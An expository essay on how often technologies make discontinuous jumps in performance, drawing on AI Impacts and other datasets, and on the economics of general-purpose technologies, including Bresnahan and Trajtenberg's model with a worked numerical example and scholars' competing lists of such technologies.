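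The airspeed record illustrates the simpler case. In August 1955 an American F-100 fighter set a record of 822 mph, and in March 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British research aircraft, raised it to 1,132 mph. Until then the record had risen by an average of 16 mph a year, so the gain of 310 mph equalled 19.4 years of progress at that rate (310 ÷ 16). Subtracting the seven months between the two flights leaves about 19 years, the figure that AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* gives.

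AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* counts 88 jumps of at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, which came from 63 events. It calls a jump moderate if it is worth ten to a hundred years and large if it is worth more. It calls a jump robust if, in the researchers' judgement, it lies clearly outside any plausible continuation of the past trend. Only ten of the events produced a jump that was both large and robust.

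| Event | Measure | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | From about 13 metres to 62.5 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Largest ship | About five times the weight of any earlier ship |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Time to send a short message across the Atlantic | From over a week to a matter of hours |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | The same | Large enough to make the 1858 jump almost invisible on a graph |
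| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude of a man-made object | From about 1 mile to 25 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | About four times the fastest liner |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Nearly double the previous record |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power compared with the same weight of TNT | From about 2 times to about 4,500 |
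| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | From about 14 hours to 24 minutes between Moscow and New York |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | From around 30 kelvin to over 90 |

Radio, the integrated circuit, the jet engine and several other inventions with a reputation for changing history are not on the list. The project found no jump in progress against syphilis from penicillin, apparently because penicillin was not much more effective than the previous drug, though it was far less unpleasant to take. Eli Whitney's cotton gin may have caused a moderate jump in the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day, but the data are poor, and American cotton production was growing just as fast before the gin.

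The events on the list vary in kind. Nuclear weapons used a newly discovered source of energy, needed a minimum mass of material to work, and cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars. The ballistic missile resembles Alcock and Brown's flight. A missile coasts for most of its journey, so it must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The first one to get across was therefore bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. Grace thinks an observer tracking rocket speeds could have predicted this.

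Some of the other jumps happened because someone wanted to build something extreme. The *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds, and its owners sold it after years of losses. The Paris Gun was mainly a weapon against morale, with a small payload and poor accuracy. Trends in product features, such as the size of ships or the firing rate of guns, averaged 4.6 jumps each, against 0.7 for the other trends. This suggests that a jump is easier to achieve in something few people have been trying hard to maximise, so a large jump may not be a sign of economic importance.

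Nearly a third of the trends contained at least one large, robust jump. The researchers chose many of the trends because they suspected a jump, so Grace treats this share as an upper limit for technology in general. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the claim that progress never jumps.

### Radio and jets in the performance records

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) found no jump of more than ten years in any of its three measures. Two of them use the bandwidth-distance product, which is the amount of information a system can carry each second multiplied by the distance it can carry it. One covers all technologies from 1840 to 2015 and the other covers optical fibre from 1975 to 2000. The third is the total capacity of cables under the Atlantic from 1956 to 2018.

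The researchers also judged that radio was probably not a jump in message speed. This is plausible, since electrical signals in a good cable already travel at around 80 percent of the speed of light. The great jump in message speed across the ocean had come with the telegraph, but only for short messages at first. The cable of 1858 took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

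The first jets put the airspeed record only a few years ahead of its previous trend. A Gloster Meteor set the first official jet record, 606 mph, in November 1945. The previous record, set in 1939, was 469 mph. At the earlier rate of 16 mph a year, that increase would have taken between eight and nine years, and it took more than six. The only jump between 1903 and 1976 equal to more than ten years' progress at the earlier rate was the Fairey Delta 2's, and by then jets had held the record for over a decade.

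The rate of progress did change, however. From the Fairey Delta 2's flight until 1965, the airspeed record rose by an average of 129 mph a year, eight times as fast as before. Progress in the land speed record also sped up. AI Impacts (2019) found that the first jet-propelled car to hold that record did not make a jump, but that progress then went from 1.8 to 164 mph a year. There is no jump of more than ten years' worth of progress if a single straight line represents the record's whole history, but there are four, of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years, all from jet cars, if several lines represent different periods. By the early 1960s progress had become so slow that a gain of 18 mph would have counted as ten years' worth.

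Sharp changes in the rate of progress appeared in 15 of the project's trends, and in 14 of these at least one of the changes coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, it partly reconciles the gradualists with their opponents. A new technology often starts close to the level of the old one, as the gradualists would expect, but then improves much faster than the old one did. The jet engine's break with the past is easier to see in the rate of improvement than in the level of performance.

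### The trend line and the data

The size of a jump depends heavily on which curve the analyst extrapolates. AI Impacts assumed that the airspeed record rose in a straight line. But the record, which was 171 mph in 1920, grew by about 4.5 percent a year until 1955. At that rate, the Fairey Delta 2's flight represented about seven years of progress, too few to count as a jump.

The *Great Eastern* is a more extreme case. The researchers had no full record of the largest ships, so they compared it with the Royal Navy's biggest sailing warships. It was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in their size. But the warships had been growing along a steeper curve, which would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s, and the *Great Eastern* was 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

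Optical fibre was 27 years ahead of the trend if the bandwidth-distance product had been growing exponentially. It was not a jump if the growth rate was itself growing exponentially, and AI Impacts preferred that curve because it fits the whole series well. This reasoning is weak, because an analyst who can choose so steep a curve after seeing all the data can make many jumps disappear. AI Impacts has a better argument, which is that the series leaves out minor improvements. Its researchers' impression is that the best copper cables and the first optical fibres differed by no more than a factor of two, or about six years of progress.

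AI Impacts also took its airspeed and land speed figures from Wikipedia without checking them. Its telecommunications study contains errors that it acknowledged in a January 2023 note but has not corrected, though it thinks they probably do not affect the overall conclusion. Grace expected further work to change many details, but not to add or remove more than three of the ten large jumps.

Sparse records also make jumps hard to judge. Two cotton gins from before Whitney's look like much bigger jumps than his, but Grace was not sure they would if the records were complete. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) uses much denser data, with 1.74 million records of electronic components from two distributors' catalogues. For each of 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips, it tracks the level that only the best 1 percent of a year's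 products reached. It counts an advance whenever this level rose more than about 26 percent above its previous best. About 78 percent of the advances were over within a single year. In three-year periods that began with an advance, the first gain made up an average of 79 percent of the total.

Progress in electronic components therefore seems to come in steps, even with plenty of data. But these steps are much smaller than the jumps AI Impacts was looking for. In a field that improves by 40 percent a year, a gain of 26 percent is less than a year's progress. The 79 percent figure is also partly a result of the method, because each period begins with a year that qualified for its large gain, so the following years tend to look small.

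### Fifty histories instead of a graph

The forecaster Nuño Sempere (2020), in *Added techprior database*, reached a different verdict on radio, rating it as a big discontinuity. Sempere took fifty technologies from a Wikipedia list, read about each one (mostly in its Wikipedia entry), and judged whether its history contained a discontinuity. The answer was yes for 19, maybe for 13 and probably not for 18. Sempere rated 11 other discontinuities as big: those in aviation, nuclear weapons, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium, radar, the automobile, the transistor and the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. The transistor was on this list even though Sempere judged only that it "maybe" had a discontinuity. The internal combustion engine was rated "probably not", with a note that its discontinuity, if it had one, would be the jet engine.

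Sempere included radio for two reasons. First, Guglielmo Marconi realised that electromagnetic waves could carry messages and succeeded in selling the idea. Second, radios became cheaper when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. Sempere did not think there was a discontinuity at the very beginning of radio.

Neither reason conflicts with AI Impacts' findings about message speed and channel capacity, because Marconi's achievement was partly commercial and the transistor changed the price of a receiver. AI Impacts' measures also don't capture the most distinctive feature of early radio, its ability to reach a ship in mid-ocean. For somebody on that ship, the wait for news from land fell from days to minutes, much as the telegraph had cut the wait for news between London and New York.

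The two methods also differ in what they count as a jump. AI Impacts checks whether one measure departed from its own past trend, so it cannot count a jump that nobody recorded in numbers. Sempere looks for any abrupt change in the whole history of a field, so a field with a long history and many branches has many chances to qualify. For example, Sempere counts Gutenberg's press as a big discontinuity. AI Impacts found that the real price of books dropped sharply after the press, but a similar drop had apparently followed the replacement of parchment by paper not long before, so the researchers did not regard the later drop as clearly exceptional.

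Sempere's sample is better for estimating how common discontinuities are, because the editors of the Wikipedia list probably did not choose technologies for their abruptness. The judgements are less reliable, because a rating of "big" has no numerical threshold and, as Sempere acknowledged, someone interested in discontinuities may see too many of them. The transistor entry, for example, is doubtful. It refers to the MOSFET, the type now used in computer chips, but the first MOSFETs were slower and less reliable than the transistors already in use.

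AI Impacts had investigated eight of Sempere's fifty technologies and found a large, robust jump in three. Sempere rated seven of the eight as big discontinuities. Sempere allowed for such differences by assuming that a third of the 12 big discontinuities would survive a stricter investigation, which would leave four of the fifty technologies, or 8 percent.

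## What makes a technology general-purpose

The concept of a general-purpose technology is largely about a technology's users and what they do with it, which a performance record leaves out. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg set out the concept in a 1992 working paper, which became a journal article in 1995. They wanted to explain why a few technologies, such as the steam engine and the electric motor, seem to have driven growth for decades at a time. Their explanation is that a technology's makers and its users keep giving each other reasons to innovate.

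### Three marks

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg picture the technologies of a period as a tree, which in its simplest form has a few basic technologies at the top and many industries that use them at the bottom. A technology at the top is pervasive, meaning that a large share of products and production systems need the task it performs. It also keeps improving, so existing users' costs fall and new users find it worth adopting. It shows innovational complementarity as well, meaning that advances in the technology make innovation more profitable for its users, whose own advances make it more profitable to improve the technology.

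The felt-tipped pen lacks this last feature, because a better pen would save offices a little money but lead few of them to start a research project. Hybrid corn is closer to what Bresnahan and Trajtenberg meant. The economist Zvi Griliches described it in 1957 as "the invention of a method of inventing", because hybridisation gave breeders a way to develop superior corn for each locality.

The industries at the bottom of the tree are the application sectors. An industry counts as one if it buys or could buy the technology, can profit from its own research, and earns more as the technology improves. Application sectors may otherwise have nothing in common.

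Later economists call the users' share of the work "co-invention", which includes new ways of running a firm as well as new products. In *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb reinterpret a study of how 86,879 American business establishments were using the internet in 2000. Establishments in larger cities were more likely to have advanced applications, such as software for managing customer relations, but somewhat less likely to have email and web browsing. They attribute this to co-invention being easier in cities, where expertise is plentiful, and to cheap communication being worth most to isolated firms. How far a technology spreads therefore depends on both what it does for each user and how hard it is to adapt.

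### The generic function

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg trace pervasiveness to a generic function, a basic task that the technology performs for all its users. They identify this function as binary logic for electronics and as continuous rotary motion for the steam engine and later the electric motor. A great many kinds of production can run off a turning shaft.

Sewing, polishing and cutting were manual jobs, and hardly anybody would have thought of using a rotating shaft for them. In many cases the switch did not pay until engines and motors cost much less for the power they gave. Once it did, users put a great deal of ingenuity into machines that could use rotary power. The steam engine therefore became general-purpose only as engines improved and other people invented things for them to drive.

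The history of steam fits the idea of rotary motion only roughly. Rosenberg and Trajtenberg (2001) acknowledge in *A General Purpose Technology at Work* that the first steam engines moved straight up and down, although most engines after James Watt's turned a shaft, at least outside mining. Bekar and colleagues side with the historians who have criticised the choice of rotary motion as the engine's key function. People had known for centuries how to convert back-and-forth motion into rotary motion, and one could equally say that the key function was to supply power anywhere.

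Rosenberg and Trajtenberg's own evidence favours this alternative. They studied the Corliss engine, which became the dominant design for large stationary steam engines in the United States in the late nineteenth century. Water power was cheap, but factories that used it had to be near suitable rivers. The Corliss engine used less fuel and ran more steadily than earlier designs, which helped steam compete with water power. They compared a list of buyers that George Corliss sent to Congress in 1869 with records of over 4,000 water-power sites, and found that Corliss engines clustered in towns and waterwheels did not. Counties with more Corliss engines in 1870 also gained more population by 1900, after allowing for other differences between them. Rotary motion cannot explain why manufacturers moved, because waterwheels provided it too.

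Bekar and colleagues leave the generic function out of their definition, partly because many ordinary technologies have one and partly to avoid fruitless arguments about what each technology's generic function is. The omission matters little, because although the generic function helps to explain why a technology spreads, a historian can establish that it spread by counting its users.

### Looking for complementarity

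Innovational complementarity is much harder to document. Rosenberg and Trajtenberg looked for improvements that the Corliss engine had prompted in particular industries. They found repeated assertions that its steadier motion let textile makers move from coarse cloth to finer yarns, and some signs that it encouraged better mill designs, but no conclusive evidence. They based their argument instead on the relocation of industry and on the larger factories that the engine made possible.

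Rosenberg and Trajtenberg argue that the costs a major invention saved, the usual measure of its importance, don't show whether it is general-purpose. A technology that saves a great deal of money doesn't qualify if its users invent nothing further, and one that saves little still can. Robert Fogel's 1964 study of American railways, for example, measured savings by comparing railways with canals, and found that they were small relative to national income. The logic is sound, but it replaces a test that economists can carry out with one that Rosenberg and Trajtenberg could not carry out directly even for the steam engine.

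Nick von Tunzelmann examined downstream inventions in a 1978 history of British steam power and judged them relatively unimportant until at least 1850. Rosenberg and Trajtenberg object that he still concentrated on the price of power and gave less attention to its reliability, its steadiness and the freedom to choose a site. The objection is reasonable, but it does not show that downstream inventions were important earlier.

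### The supplier and its users

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg model what the loop would imply if it exists. In their model, one supplier makes the general-purpose technology and chooses its quality, *z*, which for a steam engine could stand for power, economy and steadiness combined. Each application sector chooses its own level of technology, *T*, such as the efficiency of a cotton mill's machinery. The supplier and the sectors choose separately, each taking the others' choices as given.

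Let π(*w*, *z*, *T*) be what a sector earns before paying for its research, where *w* is the price of the general-purpose technology, and let *C*(*T*) be the cost of the research. The sector chooses *T* to make π − *C* as large as possible. Innovational complementarity now has an exact meaning:

∂²π/∂z∂T > 0

This cross-derivative measures how much the value of a small increase in *T* changes when *z* rises slightly. If it is positive, a given improvement to the mill's machinery is worth more when the engine is better.

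The sector raises *T* until a further small increase would add as much to its costs as to its earnings, which is the condition ∂π/∂T = C′(T). When *z* rises, complementarity raises the earnings side, so the sector increases *T* until the two sides are equal again. Differentiating the condition gives the size of the response:

dT/dz = (∂²π/∂z∂T) ÷ (C″ − ∂²π/∂T²)

The numerator is positive because of complementarity, and the denominator is positive because each further step in research costs more than the last and adds less to earnings. The sector's reaction function, which gives its best *T* for each *z*, therefore slopes upward.

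The supplier's earnings, *G*, are its profit on each unit multiplied by the number of units it sells, and its research costs *K*(*z*). It raises *z* until ∂G/∂z = K′(z). Bresnahan and Trajtenberg assume that complementarity carries over to demand, so that an increase in quality raises sales by more when users have better technology of their own. The same steps then give the supplier's response to an advance in any one sector:

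dz/dT = (∂²G/∂z∂T) ÷ (K″ − ∂²G/∂z²)

This is also positive, so progress on each side encourages progress on the other. The number of sectors that find the technology worth buying also rises with its quality and falls with its price.

A market equilibrium is a set of choices in which nobody wants to change their own, given what everyone else is doing. There is typically more than one. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg show that even the equilibrium with the most innovation falls short of what would be best for the supplier and users together.

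### Why separate decisions produce too little

The shortfall comes from two externalities, which are effects on others that a decision-maker ignores. The vertical externality is between the supplier and each user. Economists had long known that an inventor captures only part of an invention's value, but here the problem affects both supplier and user, because the price that rewards the supplier also reduces the user's reward for research.

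The horizontal externality is between users, who may not know of each other. One customer's new use for chips, for example, can lead to better chips for all the others. The supplier has to develop the improvement only once, but no user considers the others' gain when deciding how much research to do.

To prove the result, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg compare the market with a planner who sells the technology at cost and counts everybody's gains. At any given quality *z*, a market price above cost makes users' research less valuable, so they choose a lower *T* than the planner would. At any given *T*, the supplier chooses a lower *z* than the planner would because it counts only its own profit. Both reaction functions therefore lie below the planner's, and because they slope upward, each side's shortfall makes the other's worse. Some sectors may stop using the technology, which shrinks the market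 further.

The proof assumes that higher quality adds no more to the supplier's profit than to users' earnings. This assumption may not hold, because a monopolist choosing quality may care more about the customers it could gain or lose than about its other customers. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg consider the assumption more plausible than its opposite and note that the result may hold without it.

### A worked example

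In a much simpler version of the full model, each of *N* sectors creates a payoff of *zT* and splits it equally with the supplier. Research costs each sector *T*²/2 and the supplier *z*³/3.

A sector maximises *zT*/2 − *T*²/2, so its best choice is *T* = *z*/2. The supplier collects half of every sector's payoff and maximises *NzT*/2 − *z*³/3, so its best choice satisfies *z*² = *NT*/2. Combining these conditions gives *z* = *N*/4 and *T* = *N*/8. A planner deciding for everyone would maximise *NzT* − *NT*²/2 − *z*³/3. The best choices would then satisfy *T* = *z* and *z*² = *NT*, so *z* = *T* = *N*.

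| Number of sectors | Who decides | Quality *z* | Users' technology *T* | Total payoff less all research costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Everyone separately | 2 | 1 | 9.3 |
| 8 | One decision-maker | 8 | 8 | 85.3 |
| 16 | Everyone separately | 4 | 2 | 74.7 |
| 16 | One decision-maker | 16 | 16 | 682.7 |

With eight sectors, separate decisions yield about a ninth of the possible gain. The loss is this large because each cut leads to another. Suppose *T* and *z* both start at the joint optimum of 8. A sector that keeps only half of its payoff will cut *T* to 4. The supplier then does best by lowering its quality, *z*, to 4. The sectors respond by cutting *T* to 2, and the supplier lowers *z* to about 2.8. The cuts continue until *z* reaches 2 and *T* reaches 1.

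When the number of sectors doubles from eight to 16, quality doubles too, and each original sector's net return rises from 0.5 to 2. The original sectors did nothing to bring in the new ones, so their gain is a horizontal externality.

Zero innovation is also an equilibrium, because a sector gains nothing from research if *z* is zero, and the supplier gains nothing if every *T* is zero. In this example the equilibrium is easy to escape, since even a *T* of 0.01 would set off a series of responses that climbs to 2 and 1. It would be much harder to escape if research had a high minimum cost, making small initial efforts unprofitable.

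The exact figures depend on the cost formulas, and the shortfall could be much smaller with other formulas. The example therefore shows how the mechanism works, but not how large the shortfall would be in any real industry.

### Why no single price repairs it

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg show that no price gives both the supplier of a general-purpose technology and its users enough incentive to do research, so ending the supplier's monopoly pricing would not solve the problem. If the supplier sells at cost, users have the right incentive, but the supplier earns nothing to pay for its own research. If the supplier could charge every user the full value of the technology, it would have the right incentive, but users would have none. Any price in between gives both sides too little incentive.

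In the example with eight sectors, both *z* and *T* fall to zero if either side takes the whole payoff. The best split gives the users about 59 percent and produces a total gain of about 10, far below 85.3. A larger share can even lead the supplier to reduce quality. If its share rises from a half to three quarters, the sectors cut *T* from 1 to about 0.4, and the supplier, facing less demand for quality, cuts *z* from 2 to 1.5.

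At the time, some scholars and industry advocates wanted stronger patents, limits on foreign competition and looser antitrust rules for American chip makers, so that these firms could capture more of the value of their inventions. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg argued that nobody could judge such measures without also counting their effect on research by chip users throughout the economy, though they did not say that the measures would fail.

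A binding contract would work better than a price. If the supplier and one sector agreed to choose *z* and *T* to maximise their joint return, both would do more research. Every other sector would benefit from the higher quality, so each sector has a reason to wait for another to sign. Courts may also find it hard to enforce a promise to invent something.

### Large buyers and dominant suppliers

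A large buyer can start the loop if it wants better technology badly enough. In the 1950s and 1960s, the US Defense Department would pay high prices for electronic components far more advanced than suppliers could then make, and it shared the risk by guaranteeing purchases. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg think this may have set off the growth of microelectronics, but they do not think the buyer had to be a government. The Bell telephone system and IBM also contributed directly to fundamental advances. In the nineteenth century, railways needed steel rails, and both locomotives and steamships needed metal that could contain steam. Spending on these metals paid for much of the improvement in materials that other industries later used.

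The example shows why an ordinary firm might not commit to a higher *T*. Suppose one of the eight sectors commits to a *T* of 2 instead of 1. The supplier raises *z* from 2 to about 2.2, and the other sectors raise *T* to about 1.1. The supplier gains about 1.8 and the other seven sectors together gain about 0.75, but the committed sector's own return falls from 0.5 to 0.2. A defence ministry might accept that loss because it values the performance for other reasons, but its spending helps the other users only if they can use what it pays for.

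A dominant supplier can also coordinate the two sides. For years IBM in computing and AT&T in telephones could set the direction of their technology and encourage others to develop complementary technology. When competition eroded their positions, firms turned to alliances, consortia and standards committees. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg thought these probably left most of the externalities in place.

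Bresnahan and Yin (2010), in *Reallocating innovative resources around growth bottlenecks*, point out that a dominant supplier wants everyone to keep investing around its own products and has little reason to risk a change of direction. In their account, IBM's mainframe computers first made a large contribution to growth and then became a bottleneck. Newcomers could not challenge IBM directly, so they built minicomputers and workstations for customers whom the mainframe served badly. Those machines eventually became good enough to attract IBM's own customers.

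### Seeing the other side's next move

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg also consider a version of the model in which the supplier and users take turns, each developing its next generation in response to the other's latest one. If neither side can anticipate the other at all, *z* and *T* end up at the same levels as in the one-period model. With better foresight, *z* and *T* eventually reach higher levels, and each step is larger. They represent poor foresight by giving the future less weight in each side's decisions, which they admit is a shortcut.

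Sharing information between the maker of a technology and its customers can raise the rate of innovation without any change in prices. In 1991, personal computer makers knew that Intel expected to release its next microprocessor in late 1992, with at least twice the performance of the current one. They could start designing computers around it, but they needed the chip itself to finish. Intel made other computer parts at no profit, partly to learn what its customers would want from future microprocessors.

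A harder problem arises when the two sides don't know that they could be useful to each other. In *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse* (Bresnahan 2012), an inventor's expected gain is the invention's value alone, minus its cost, plus a share of the value it would have in combination with somebody else's invention. The inventor multiplies that share by the estimated chance that a suitable partner exists. Suppose an invention costs 10, is worth 8 alone, and would bring its inventor another 6 in combination. It is worth making if the partner is certain, but not if the inventor puts the chance at one in five. Once the other invention is on sale, the inventor can examine it and may decide to go ahead. Bresnahan argues that such ignorance was common in the history of office computing, where few firms could plan a general-purpose technology around uses that nobody had yet invented.

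### What the model leaves out

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's 1992 model covers only one technology and the sectors that use it, so it cannot show whether the engineers and money that go into a general-purpose technology would have produced as much elsewhere. They acknowledge that they infer the technology's effect on national growth instead of deriving it.

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg proposed a way to look for that effect in figures on research and productivity. When both sides advance together, the gain is larger than the sum of the gains from each advancing alone. In the example, starting from a *z* of 2 and a *T* of 1, raising *z* by one adds 1 to a sector's payoff and raising *T* by one adds 2, but raising both adds 4. They expected this joint effect to be strong early in a technology's era and to fade later. They also expected a dollar spent on the supplier's research to yield more in total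 than a dollar spent on research in any one application sector. They left the estimates for future work because that would first require identifying the application sectors and finding figures for their research.

Later economists modeled the whole economy, usually by assuming that there is one general-purpose technology at a time and that all sectors use it in the same way. Bresnahan and Yin consider these assumptions convenient but inaccurate. The assumptions also leave out the differences between users that, in Bresnahan and Yin's history of computing, gave IBM's eventual rivals markets in which to grow.

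The model also has no variable for novelty. Users respond in the same way to a rise in *z* whether it comes from a new scientific principle or from better valves. The Corliss engine was an improved version of the steam engine, a machine already well over a century old, yet it helped steam displace water power in American factories. The electric motor took over the same generic function, although it worked on an entirely different principle.

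## Which technologies belong on the list

Historians have to decide which technologies fit Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model. Scholars' lists range from two entries to two dozen. None of the four lists below has a separate entry for radio, the integrated circuit or the jet engine, although several include a larger technology that contains one of them.

### From two technologies to twenty-four

The longest of the four is in Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar's 2005 book, *Economic Transformations*. Its 24 technologies span some eleven thousand years.

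- Prehistory and antiquity: the domestication of plants, the domestication of animals, the smelting of ore, the wheel, writing, bronze and iron.
- The Middle Ages to the sixteenth century: the waterwheel, the three-masted sailing ship and printing.
- The late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries: the steam engine, the factory system, the railway, the iron steamship, the internal combustion engine and electricity.
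- The twentieth century and after: the motor vehicle, the aeroplane, mass production, the computer, lean production, the internet, biotechnology and nanotechnology.

Most of these are products or processes, but the factory system, mass production and lean production are ways of organising work. Nanotechnology was largely a forecast in 2005, and Bekar and colleagues still described it as emerging in their later review.

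Jovanovic and Rousseau's *General Purpose Technologies* (2005) concentrates on electricity and information technology, which they consider perhaps the two most important so far. They see no sharp boundary between general purpose technologies and others, because most technologies spread, improve and prompt further inventions to some degree.

"General Purpose Technologies," by Boyan Jovanovic and Peter Rousseau, dates the eras of electricity and information technology by the same rule. An era starts when the technology reaches a 1 percent share in the median industry. For electricity, this is the share of horsepower in each manufacturing industry, and for information technology, it is the share of computers and software in each industry's capital. The rule gives 1894 for electricity, which is also the paper's date for the hydroelectric plant at Niagara Falls, and 1971 for information technology,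 the year of Intel's first microprocessor. Both eras could be dated earlier, since Thomas Edison's central power station opened in 1882 and a mainframe computer predicted the winner of the American presidential election in 1952.

Different manufacturing industries adopted electricity at about the same time, but information technology spread less evenly. By 1975 it made up more than 5 percent of capital in the leading industries, while some others made little use of it until after 1985. Its price fell at least 100 times as fast as the price of electricity had, and patents and trademarks increased much more than they had with electricity. Electricity therefore ranks higher for breadth of use, and information technology ranks higher for speed of improvement. The comparison of breadth is rough because electricity's spread is measured by its share of an industry's horsepower and information technology's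 by its share of capital.

Jovanovic and Rousseau end the electricity era around 1930, when adoption in manufacturing levelled off. Bekar and colleagues object that many later inventions could not have existed without electricity, so its era as a general-purpose technology is far from over. Jovanovic and Rousseau are dating the switch to electric power in factories, while Bekar and colleagues are considering how long electricity continues to make new inventions possible.

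*Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006), by the economist Vernon Ruttan, has a narrower subject, which is how military spending shaped American technology. Ruttan's six general-purpose technologies are interchangeable parts and mass production, military and commercial aircraft, nuclear energy, computers and semiconductors, the internet, and the space industries. Railways and electricity are missing, as expected in a book about military procurement. Nuclear energy is the most doubtful entry, since its main civilian use is to generate electricity, which coal, gas and falling water can also do.

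Robert Gordon, an economist who studies American growth, asked in 2000 whether computers and the internet measured up to the great inventions of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and concluded that they did not. He grouped the earlier inventions into five clusters: electricity, the internal combustion engine, petroleum and chemicals, communications and entertainment, and running water and sanitation. He included indoor plumbing because he cared about living standards as well as output. An economist looking for inventions that make research more profitable in other industries would have less reason to include it.

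| List | Radio | Integrated circuit | Jet engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar's 24 | No entry; one of the devices that electricity powers | No entry; part of the cluster that supports the computer | No entry; the aeroplane has one |
| Jovanovic and Rousseau's two | No entry | Within information technology, whose era they date from a microprocessor | No entry |
| Ruttan's six | No entry | Within computers and semiconductors | Within military and commercial aircraft |
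| Gordon's five clusters | Within communications and entertainment | Outside the clusters, as part of the computing that Gordon compared with them | Within the internal combustion cluster, which includes air transport |

A part of a general-purpose technology is not necessarily general-purpose itself. Listing the aeroplane does not make the jet engine general-purpose, just as listing the motor vehicle does not make the tyre general-purpose. A component can also have more uses than the listed product. Integrated circuits are used in computers, but they also control washing machines and car brakes.

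### Six characteristics

Bekar and colleagues want historians to settle membership by research into each technology, and give six characteristics to look for.

1. It develops together with the technologies that support it. Engineers use computers to design chips, for example, and better chips make better computers.
2. It makes many other inventions possible or affordable. Electricity helped to make the electronic computer possible, and the computer made the internet possible.
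3. Some of its effects transform economic, social or political life, as social media have changed politics.
4. It has no close substitutes. In most of its applications nothing else will do the job, and the whole system stops without it.
5. It has a wide array of applications across the economy.
6. It starts out crude, often with a narrow range of uses, and becomes more complex. The electronic computer was clearly not general-purpose in 1950 and clearly was by 1990, but no date in between marks the change.

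Potential uses alone do not qualify a technology for the list. Hydrogen fuel cells could have many uses, but when Bekar and colleagues wrote, the cells were not yet efficient enough for most of the economy to adopt.

They defend the three-masted sailing ship in the most detail, because some readers had denied that it belonged on the list. Shipbuilders combined three known types of sail and replaced overlapping hull planks with planks laid edge to edge and sealed. Ships became safer in rough seas and better at sailing against the wind, and navigation improved at the same time. The ships carried freight, passengers, guns and messages across oceans, which nothing else could do until the iron steamship. The trade they made possible encouraged joint-stock companies and marine insurance. It also enabled European colonialism and the Atlantic slave trade.

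This is a strong case for the ship's importance, and the links to finance and trade are fairly direct. Another example from the 2005 book is less convincing. When Columbus crossed the Atlantic, the navigators found that the compass needle's angle to true north kept changing. In 1600 William Gilbert proposed that the Earth was a giant magnet, and the book calls his work an enormous step towards the dynamo. By this reasoning the sailing ship gets some credit for electric power, so the number of inventions a technology is said to have enabled depends largely on how far the historian traces its influence.

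Bekar and colleagues accept that technologies lie along a continuum and that some will fall just short of being general-purpose. They argue that historians can prove a technology is general-purpose by finding all six characteristics, but can seldom prove that it is not, because later research may find a characteristic that earlier research missed. They make an exception for things like pens and screws, whose uses they think a historian could list in full, though this seems doubtful for screws. Their general rule makes it much easier to add a technology to the list than to remove one.

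### Many uses or wide use

Bekar and colleagues offer two definitions. Both require a technology to keep improving and to lead to many further inventions in the industries that use it. The narrow definition also requires it to have many uses across most of the economy, while the broad one requires only that most of the economy use it, even if for a single purpose. Electricity meets both, since it lights rooms, turns motors and plates metal. The railway, the printing press, the motor vehicle and the aeroplane meet only the broad definition.

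Some theorists prefer a broad definition of general-purpose technology because they want to study how such technologies interact and replace one another. A very strict definition tends to leave only one for each period of history, with no others for it to interact with. Biotechnology, nanotechnology and robotics, for instance, are developing at the same time, and each affects the others. This is a good reason for a theorist to want a longer list, but it does not show that all the technologies on it work in the same way.

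Joel Mokyr questioned the list of general-purpose technologies in *Economic Transformations* in a 2006 review of the book. Electric power and microprocessors go directly into the production of many other goods, but in Mokyr's view ships and printing presses each have one final output, which people then use in many ways. He also asked why the wheel should qualify if the ball bearing, the pulley and the lever do not, and pointed out that almost any machine needs screws.

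Mokyr draws too sharp a contrast between inputs and outputs. Transport is a shipping company's output, but an input for every manufacturer that sells overseas. A manufacturer can redesign its products and factories around cheap transport much as it can around cheap power. The complaint about screws and ball bearings is harder to answer, because they are plainly inputs and have many uses.

Mokyr had more praise for the book's distinction between two kinds of radical invention. A use-radical invention does a job very differently from earlier techniques but relies on familiar principles. The printing press, which drew partly on the minting of coins, is an example. A technology-radical invention relies on new principles and has no obvious predecessors. Mokyr's examples are mechanical clocks, hot-air balloons, smallpox vaccination and X-rays. Printing is on the list of 24 general-purpose technologies,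 but none of Mokyr's four examples is. Bekar and colleagues decline to use Mokyr's category of macroinventions in their growth theory because it also includes spectacles, the bicycle and the screw propeller.

### The laser

In the published version of their chapter, Jovanovic and Rousseau define a technology as general-purpose only if it has a "protracted aggregate impact", a long-lasting effect on the whole economy. Bekar and colleagues think a definition should leave such effects out. If scholars include only technologies that affected the whole economy, they cannot ask whether general-purpose technologies always do so, or under what conditions. Older growth models had the same fault. They defined technology so that any change in it immediately changed productivity, so they could not represent the 1980s, when computers were improving quickly but measured productivity was not.

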